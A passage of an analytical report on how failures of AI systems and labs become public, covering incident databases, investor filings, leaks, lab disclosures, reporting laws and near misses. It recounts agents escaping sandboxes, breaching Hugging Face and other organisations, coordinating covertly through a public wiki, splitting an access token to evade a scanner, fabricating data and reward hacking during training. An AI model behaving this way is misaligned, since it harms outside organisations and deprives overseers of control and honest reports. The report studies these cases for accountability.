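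But these estimates are rough. OpenAI measured the share of bad replies on conversations it called "challenging", so applying that share to every conversation about suicide probably exaggerates the harm in both years. There were no figures for its older models or for its competitors, whose market share was growing. The only evidence of improvement is OpenAI's account of its own progress. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. When they allowed for errors in the estimates, they estimated a 59 percent chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10 percent chance that both rose. In 32 percent of their simulations, the trends were too weak to classify.

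The evidence that the databases miss most cases is much stronger. The AIID recorded six individual cases for 2025, or about one for every 670,000 of the estimated 4 million bad replies. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, the database includes fewer than one in 6,000. The recorded cases are far from typical, since they include suicides, while most bad replies presumably led to no injury. By this measure, the databases make the companies look better than they are.

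### Incidents compared with use

An insurer of AI products needs a figure like road deaths per mile driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build a rough one for advanced AI in general. Their incident index averages four series, each set to 1 in its first year: AIID entries, lawsuits, and the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish on matters such as banned accounts and reported content. Their usage index combines numbers of users and messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on model access.

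Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80 percent. The ratio fell whichever single source Trout and colleagues left out, although by only 69 percent without the AIID. They call the result directional rather than definitive, because they had only three yearly points and some series had no data for 2023. The project's leader works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and two of his many co-authors work at Anthropic and OpenAI. The incident index also counts both harms that happened and harms that the companies prevented, for example by banning accounts before anyone was hurt.

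A falling ratio could also mean that journalists and contributors are recording a smaller share of incidents. A newspaper won't print 19 times as many stories about AI failures just because people use AI 19 times as much. Business spending on access to models grew about 25-fold, while AIID entries on this kind of AI only roughly doubled. If the chance of an incident being recorded fell by 80 percent, the ratio would also fall by 80 percent without any improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention.

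Their only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller change. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation figures rose 5.1 times and daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8 times, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12 percent. This ratio doesn't depend on news coverage, but a company that gets better at finding violations will report more of them, so the true improvement could be larger. Still, the size of the improvement depends heavily on which incidents one counts.

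Customer use is also the wrong denominator for many of the failures that critics cite. When a model breaks out of a test, the relevant denominator is the number of tests the lab ran. A lab could halve its chatbot's rate of bad answers and still be careless about containment, or the other way round.

### What companies tell investors

Companies could fill some of the gaps in news coverage by reporting their own failures. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they may be liable if they mislead investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with 18,229 of these filings from 328 companies. They matched 1,901 incidents to a company that had filed both before and after the incident.

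In 950 of the 1,901 incidents, about half, the company disclosed that type of risk neither in the filings in force beforehand nor in its next regular filing. The 24 risk types include privacy violations, false information and unreliable performance. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed the Gemini incident's type of risk in its filings before and after the event, but never disclosed the Turkish incident's type.

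This pattern is typical. The filings covered the risk type of 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2 percent of harms to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money and leave out those that fall on the public. But the share of incidents whose risk type companies did not disclose fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, so the average of one half no longer describes current filings.

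Companies now disclose more about AI risks, but they haven't become more candid about particular failures. A sentence as vague as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" is enough for a match. Companies mostly added such warnings at the same time, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and only 6 percent of the additions came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. In January 2026, Meta warned investors that its AI tools were exposed to new kinds of attack. In April, hackers tricked its support chatbot into handing over Instagram accounts. When Meta next revised the warning, it added nothing specific about the incident. Readers can learn about the general risks of AI from these filings, but they learn very little about which companies are careful.

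Allmendinger and colleagues also state that companies themselves report fewer than 2 percent of incidents. They counted only reports in securities filings, where companies disclosed 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents, or 1.7 percent. They did not check blog posts, press statements or the technical reports that labs publish with new models, where a lab would normally describe a failure. The figure therefore does not show that AI companies hide the other 98 percent. The incidents were already public, so the study's data cannot show how many failures stayed secret. Companies may also have had a lawful reason for leaving an incident out of their filings, since one misleading answer from a search engine is unlikely to matter to Alphabet's investors.

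The matched sample excludes private companies, so it omits OpenAI and Anthropic. But the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic also ranks high. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76 percent of the matched incidents. Many of those incidents concern cars, warehouses or social media, so the 2 percent figure is weak evidence about secrecy at frontier labs. It does show that securities filings are a poor place to look for failures that news coverage missed.

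### Which failures get through

Mengesha and colleagues list the features that make a harm more likely to get through all six stages, and the news over-represents failures with these features. Such a harm is sudden, dramatic, new and obviously due to AI. It happens to consumers, and the victim has the means and the will to complain. It also helps if the harm happens in English. Their examples are an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and a self-driving car in a fatal crash that a regulator investigates.

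Cases of algorithmic bias that end up in court have a moderate chance of inclusion in incident databases, while slow and scattered harms have a low one. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the problem. Private harms, such as a bad reply to a suicidal user who tells nobody, are also likely to go unrecorded. So are failed attacks, because attackers don't announce them.

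When Grok posted antisemitic remarks, millions of people could see them and identify the company responsible without a leak. A skipped safety test or an unmonitored alarm may harm no one and leave evidence only inside the company. The news therefore covers how products behave in public much better than how labs work internally, although a lab's internal work is better evidence of how careful it is.

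New laws will do little to correct these selection effects in the public databases. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. California's frontier AI law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control at a handful of developers, and neither requires developers to disclose these incidents publicly. Failures inside a lab still mostly become public when an employee leaks them, an outsider discovers them or the lab chooses to disclose them.

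## How failures inside AI labs became public

Employee leaks, victims' complaints and labs' own announcements tend to reveal different kinds of failure, at different speeds. The table, compiled for this report, covers ten episodes from 2023 to September 2026 and is not a random sample. It is meant to show the variety of routes, so the number of episodes per route is not meaningful. Eight of the ten concern OpenAI, which may reflect how much it discloses and how closely outsiders watch it, as well as how carefully it works.

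| Episode | When it happened | When the lab knew | When the public knew | Found or revealed by | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker copies details of OpenAI's technology from a staff forum | Early 2023 | 2023 | July 2024 | Two insiders | Leak |
| OpenAI's exit agreements threaten leavers' equity | Until May 2024 | Throughout | May 2024 | Former employees | Leak |
| GPT-4o update flatters users | April 2025 | Partly before release | Within days | Users | Users |
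| Adam Raine, 16, dies by suicide after months of talking to ChatGPT | April 2025 | At the time, according to the lawsuit | August 2025 | His parents | Lawsuit |
| xAI's Grok posts antisemitic remarks | July 2025 | Almost at once | At once | Users | Users |
| OpenAI model escapes a test environment and posts to GitHub | By July 2026 | By July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | OpenAI | The lab itself |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face | Victim, then the lab |
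| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | The lab itself |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki | May–July 2026 | Probably by late June | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers | Outside researchers and a leak |
| Six further cases at OpenAI | From October 2025 | By September 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | The lab itself |

### Fast routes and slow ones

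Failures in products that the public uses become known almost at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later admitted that, before the release, some of its testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off.

Failures inside a lab can take much longer to become public. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. Executives told employees, but the public found out only in July 2024, when two people familiar with the incident spoke to reporters, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

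Delays in disclosure make the most recent period look better than it was. If internal failures typically take a year to surface, a count made in October 2026 will miss most of those from 2026. Insurers face the same problem, so they set money aside for accidents that have happened but haven't been reported yet.

Evidence of a failure is sometimes public before outsiders recognize it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, discusses a case that OpenAI described in July 2026. Researchers had told an unreleased model to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model got out of its sandbox, the isolated computer it was running on, and submitted the results to a contest run as a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Six later record-setting entries used the submission. Anyone could read the submission, but the public learned how it got there only when OpenAI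 explained.

One disclosure can also lead to another. Anthropic announced on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. That was nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. The earlier case may have prompted Anthropic to search its own logs, or made staying silent seem riskier. Several disclosures in one summer don't prove that the failures happened close together.

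### Who told whom about Hugging Face

Published accounts disagree about who discovered OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, writes that OpenAI was unaware of the hack until Hugging Face informed it weeks later. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The fullest primary documents are Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. They give this sequence:

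- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. It did not know which model was responsible, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. Nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face.
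- On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation.
- On 21 July, OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI therefore contacted Hugging Face, which supplied the information that tied the two investigations together, seven days after the break-in ended. OpenAI's claim that it discovered the problem internally is accurate only for the trouble on its own network. OpenAI gave the same account in an August talk, except that the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the first contact to 16 July.

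Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI, and Hugging Face's post confirms only the first step. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined how the models had behaved, but that OpenAI set the terms and limited the review to roughly the week of the breach. OpenAI went public quickly, within a day of making the connection. But by then Hugging Face had gone to the police and had an OpenAI server name in its evidence, so OpenAI might not have been able to stay silent for long.

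The technical report also describes three earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to one of the cybersecurity tests, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the software store. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

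According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant, although colleagues had seen it in May. When the lab "knew" therefore depends on who counts as the lab. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. The public would probably never have heard of any of the three warnings without the breach and the investigation that followed, so in that respect the public record makes labs look better than they are.

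### The wiki incident

The breach prompted four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, to ask whether AI agents had left traces elsewhere on the internet. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they used an AI model to suggest which kinds of website to check. In August they found DSEWiki, a German wiki for software developers.

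The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents then added roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers counted about 18,000 posts when they included a few other sites. The agents were supposed to solve timed web research tasks separately, but they used the wiki to exchange answers and tips, including ways around their restrictions.

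The first post appeared on 24 May. A moderator noticed the flood of posts on 2 June and began deleting them as spam, and some agents responded by making backup pages. About 13,000 edits followed in the week from 16 June. On 21 June, someone using OpenAI's office network in San Francisco browsed the site. The posts stopped the next day, apart from a brief return in early July. The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had found the posts and shut the agents down. The evidence is circumstantial, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise.

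The public first learned of the episode on 4 September, when the researchers published their report and Reuters ran an exclusive. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Insiders also told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. The next day it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode but did not say when it had found out.

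OpenAI said it had treated the episode as research on misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intend, and so as a topic for technical publications. It had handled the Hugging Face breach through the usual procedure for security incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, OpenAI also disputed that the agents had hacked anything. The distinction is reasonable, since editing a wiki that anyone may edit is different from breaking into a company's servers. But the agents had still put thousands of unwanted posts on someone else's website, and a moderator had to delete them.

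OpenAI had also come close to disclosing the incident. In a post on 26 August, it said that agents had found unauthorised ways to communicate during training, often by leaving a note in an external system. It illustrated this with an invented web address and called the example hypothetical but "highly representative". If Reuters' sources are right, officials already knew of a real example.

The evidence was on public pages for about three months before any outsider connected it with OpenAI, even though some accounts had names like OpenAIResearcher. The moderator had noticed the posts but had not recognised what they were, so the episode passed the first stage of the reporting filter and stopped at the second. If another lab's agents used less obvious names, they might never have been traced, which would leave OpenAI overrepresented on the list.

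Once people started looking, they quickly found more. By 10 September, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts. Few had independent confirmation, and volunteers could not link most of the new sites to a particular company. The finds show that the earlier record was incomplete. They do not show that there were 14 separate failures, because one flaw in one training setup could account for many of the sites.

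### Six disclosures and a warning

On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases, along with a procedure for reporting such behaviour in future. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe them:

- During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data.
- An unreleased model inserted instructions to ignore its developers into its own working notes, 27 times.
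- A model looked for other people's access keys online, then fabricated the company earnings it had failed to find.
- Models twice uploaded files to public websites without asking the user.
- Agents in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board.
- Agents working together shared a workbook through public websites, despite instructions to use only local files.

Under the procedure, any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, particularly those that involve other companies, take longer. An employee who thinks a case should be published can appeal to senior leadership. The deadlines are an improvement, since the earliest of the six cases dated from the previous October, but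 they help only if someone flags the case.

The procedure also affects which cases appear first. According to Martin, OpenAI had already investigated the six or needed only a minor investigation to finish. A first batch chosen this way will tend to leave out failures that harmed outsiders, because those usually take longer to investigate, so the six may be milder than the cases still in the queue. The fifth case may also not be new. Its message board closely resembles the one OpenAI described in its August report on Hugging Face, so a critic who lists both may be counting one failure twice.

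OpenAI warned that the six cases "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". The warning serves OpenAI's interests, but it is also correct, because the six cases come without the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Only OpenAI could supply one, and its August post did chart how often agents communicated without permission over one training run.

### What leaks select for

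The more people know a secret, the more likely it is to leak. If each person who knows it has an independent 1 percent chance of telling a journalist, the chance that it comes out is about 10 percent with ten people and about 87 percent with 200. A policy that applies to every departing employee is therefore much more likely to leak than an alarm that a few engineers ignored one night.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign exit agreements in which they promised never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the equity clause, and within days the company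 released former employees from the agreements.

The agreements were also easy to leak, because a journalist can quote a clause and readers will see at once what is wrong with it. According to Redwood Research, the evidence about the Hugging Face breach included more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. An insider could hardly have expected a newspaper or its readers to make sense of them. Leaks will therefore reveal a lab's contracts and quarrels more readily than its technical failures, which are more relevant to whether it can control its models.

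People who leak usually have a reason, such as having left on bad terms or wanting outsiders to reopen an argument they lost. Reuters' sources on the wiki incident described a dispute over how widely to investigate. If everyone at OpenAI had agreed that the wiki was a research matter, nobody would have had much reason to call a reporter. A lab whose staff all accept poor practice may therefore leak less, and look better, than one whose safety researchers object to it.

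Exit terms like OpenAI's suppress leaks, and so does the fear of dismissal. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned its board about weak security. He said the warning was a major reason for his firing, which OpenAI denied, but the firing could make colleagues more cautious whichever account was true. Suppression has the largest proportional effect on secrets that few people know. Suppose each person who knows a secret independently has a 1 percent chance of talking. If fear halves that chance, the chance of a leak falls from 87 to 63 percent when 200 people know, but from about 10 to 5 percent when ten do.

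### The penalty on candour

A lab that reports its own failures gives its critics a longer list, as does a lab that tests more. If OpenAI's six cases were counted separately, the table would have 15 entries, and eight of them would be there because a lab reported on itself.

When OpenAI published its account of the GitHub escape, Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing access to the model and for describing the problem so openly. He then spent most of a long post arguing that OpenAI had restored access without fixing the underlying fault. His criticism may well be right, but he could make it in such detail only because of what OpenAI had published. He also writes that OpenAI kept the report off its main account because the company worried that people would see the report as self-promotion.

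Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied how nine safety-critical industries in the United States collect reports. They found that few reporting systems succeed at both learning from failures and holding companies responsible for them. Companies that expect a fine will not volunteer what they know, so one answer is to run separate systems for the two purposes. A public list of failures does not separate them, because anyone can use a report written for learning as an accusation.

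Staying silent can also harm a lab if the failure later becomes public. After the wiki incident came out, Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, promised hearings if his party won the House in November. He said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. A lab that cares only about its reputation will do better to stay silent when the harm from being found out, multiplied by its probability, is less than the harm from disclosure. Discovery is likely after a break-in at another company and unlikely when a failure leaves evidence only on the lab's own machines. Labs will therefore tend not to disclose serious internal failures unless they have other motives for candour or the law requires disclosure.

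A partial correction is to compare labs only on failures that users, victims or outside researchers revealed, since their disclosure depends less on the lab's honesty. But that comparison leaves out most of what happens inside a lab, and it still penalises companies whose agents are easy to identify.

### What labs must report, and to whom

The American and European reporting laws differ in what they cover and how fast a lab must report. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's law is the RAISE Act. The deadlines under the EU's AI Act come from a code of practice that OpenAI has signed.

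| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered models or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model that materially raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | New York State |
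| EU AI Act and code | Serious incidents, including major cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2 days for the gravest, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

The thresholds for mandatory reporting are high. California's law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody died or was hurt, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American laws passed so far would not have covered the wiki incident either. SB 53 also protects some employees from retaliation if they warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers, but does not give them the same protection for talking to a journalist.

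The European rules are broader, but the wiki incident still does not fit them well. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant site full of agents' posts is not clearly a cybersecurity breach or a serious harm. OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission anyway. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September, three days after the Reuters story, but would not say when it had received the report.

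## Averted problems and near misses

An averted problem is a harm that someone deliberately prevented. Most reporting rules concern harm that has already happened, so a lab that prevents harm usually has nothing to report. There is also no victim to complain and no accident for journalists to cover, and if the lab announces what it did, sceptics can reply that the harm would not have happened anyway. Frances Kelsey, the official who delayed American approval of the drug thalidomide, is famous for preventing harm, but that is because the drug injured thousands of babies in countries that had approved it.

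### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. It could then calculate that a pensioner born in 1930 was minus 30 years old, or reject a credit card that expired in 2000. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars finding and repairing such code. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were the reason.

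A special committee of the US Senate called its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000). Some of the best evidence for that view comes from systems that nobody had repaired in time. In 1997 a supermarket near Detroit sued over its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. At a hospital in Sheffield, a program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000 and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome test results. Engineers could also set a computer's clock forward and see what failed. Martyn Thomas, who had led Deloitte's international work on the problem, argued in a 2017 lecture, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, that the repairs had prevented a great many failures.

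The economist John Quiggin disagreed in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), arguing that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke. Countries that had started late or spent little had few serious problems, and so did small businesses and schools that weren't ready.

His comparison is informative, but the groups differed in other ways. Late starters could buy software that someone else had already repaired, and countries that spent little often depended less on computers. The comparison is also better evidence about typical failures than about the worst ones. A school can safely wait for its timetable program to break, but a bank that does the same with its payment system risks serious harm, even if most banks that took the risk would be fine. The repairs to critical systems were probably worth the money, and much of the rest probably wasn't.

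Even this disputed evidence is much better than what outsiders have about AI labs. Thousands of organisations had the same fault, some of them did little about it, and everyone knew which date to watch. Outsiders judging a lab usually have one company's account of one problem.

### Problems caught in training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of this kind. It concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks in artificial settings called environments and earns rewards for doing well. A model is reward hacking when it earns the reward without doing the task.

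In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from an earlier copy without these habits, and changed the training environments.

By spring Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of those in use and put them back only after repairs. The review worked, but it came late for any model that had already trained on the flagged ones. Anthropic also admits that human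 reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To see what it might have averted, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 of its own environments that models had hacked or could have hacked. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside companies' systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad in the same cybersecurity simulations.

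The experiment is good evidence that bad environments can produce a dangerous model. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened without the April freeze, because Anthropic trained this model on a high concentration of flawed environments, while a neglected production run would have mixed them with many sound ones. Anthropic also ran the experiment itself and benefits if readers believe its precautions mattered.

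### Pauses and a shelved release

Labs sometimes publicly pause work, and both critics and defenders cite these pauses. The table gives a judgement on each of the main cases from 2026 and on the training problems above.

| Action | Working safeguard or late catch? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of training (February) | Safeguard | Nothing directly |
| Anthropic freezes its training environments (April) | Both | The published results of its experiment |
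| OpenAI pauses internal access to a model (by July) | Both | The model's post on GitHub |
| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations and some RL (after its July disclosure) | Late catch | Outside testers would know that their work stopped |
| OpenAI pauses some RL for two weeks (August) | Late for Hugging Face, possibly in time for its next model | Very little |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | Late catch | Little, beyond what it releases later |
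| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Safeguard, if the reports are right | That the model is not on sale |

The July pause followed the model's escape to GitHub. In a thezvi post on the episode, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that limited, monitored use had revealed behaviour its earlier tests had missed. In one case, after a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, the model split the token in two, disguised the halves and later put them back together. OpenAI built new tests and better monitoring, then replayed some of the old cases. According to OpenAI, the only source for the replay results, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was minor.

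OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Other research continued.

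An expensive pause would be some evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" and that the new controls would add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of its training. The continuing cost is more persuasive than the initial one, since a company that only wanted good publicity could have paused and then carried on as before. But nobody outside OpenAI can audit either claim.

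The labs disagreed about whether pausing was necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said days earlier that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic was referring only to its own models, so both companies could be right. The dispute resembles the one over whether the Year 2000 repairs were necessary, except that here there are no late starters to compare.

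After disclosing on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly halted internal ones, and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. It conceded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed both companies' breaches on preventable weaknesses in the environments that people had built. Before restarting, Anthropic added software that blocks escape attempts in real time and alerts a human, which it could presumably have done before the breaches.

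In September OpenAI paused again, this time for its most capable models. *Scoop*, an Axios article by Mills (2026), describes the disclosures around that announcement, including a leak by agents of 53 images from ChatGPT users and a breach of an Australian government website. Days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a test stopping a release, but outsiders can't see the results or tell how bad they had to be before OpenAI gave up the date.

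Lists of failures rarely include decisions that averted a problem, which makes labs look worse than they are. However, labs choose which averted problems to describe, so their own accounts are also selective. For example, a lab can describe throwing away three days of training without mentioning another week of training that it should have thrown away.

### What system cards add

A system card is the report that a lab publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities and test results. It can include failures that outsiders would otherwise not hear about. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared in one set of agent tests. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it included when it released the model. The tests therefore revealed a weakness in the model,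 but whether Anthropic averted any harm depends on those safeguards.

Outside checks on these reports are narrow. METR (2026) reports that it had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and looked at whether the model would speed up AI research. It did not assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

System cards can also miss serious problems. In its later study of the cyber breaches, Anthropic says that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. The company also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, which made the breaches look mainly like operational failures.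 It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic has since given METR much wider access to investigate, initially for eight weeks.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September Mills reported, relying on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents include escaping sandboxes, creating message boards and trying to avoid monitoring. Some occurred in real use and some in tests, including tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The total includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm.

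The article adds that labs do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small failure rate can produce a large count. According to Mills, the system card for Opus 5.5 shows that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic stressed that these tests were adversarial and that the model couldn't solve the task without escaping.

At a rate of 1.5 percent, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts and 300,000 runs would produce 4,500. Reaching 10,000 attempts would take about 667,000 runs, and reaching 20,000 would take twice as many.

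But most runs are not adversarial experiments, so the 1.5 percent is not a sound estimate for all runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 5 reports that the company's monitoring of internal use caught attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's outputs. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take at least 100 million outputs. That volume is realistic, since Anthropic alone later searched 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did in one run). So 10,000 incidents could come from a model that misbehaves once in 67 difficult tests or from one that misbehaves less than once in 10,000 ordinary outputs.

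The Axios count suggests that the published episodes are a tiny fraction of what the labs have noticed. Critics who assume there is more to find are probably right, although much of what remains may be failed attempts. The count can't be used to measure how reliable the models are, because it mixes both situations and covers at least two companies.

### Near misses in the files

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If an organisation doesn't disclose its near misses, its public record can look excellent until someone examines its internal files.

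In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the safety record of American nuclear weapons. The United States had kept thousands of warheads for decades without an accidental nuclear war. Sagan treated that record as a hard test for the theory that complex, tightly linked systems will sooner or later have serious accidents. Through declassified documents and interviews with people who had served, he found a series of close calls that had been concealed from the public.

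Two near misses happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights. Three days later, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba toward Florida, because operators were running a test tape just as a satellite appeared over the horizon.

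Something always stopped the chain of events, as a defender of the system could point out, but at Volk Field it was a man in a car. Sagan searched for close calls, so his cases don't show how often they happen. They do show that serious failures can occur during decades without a disaster, and that outsiders may not learn of them for thirty years.

The logs of AI labs are the nearest equivalent to Sagan's archives, and searches of them have so far turned up events that nobody had noticed. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to review its own tests (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). According to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them, or about one affected run in 23,500. Two of the three organisations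 told Anthropic they had not detected the activity (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). OpenAI has also been reviewing old logs with outside experts, according to CTech.

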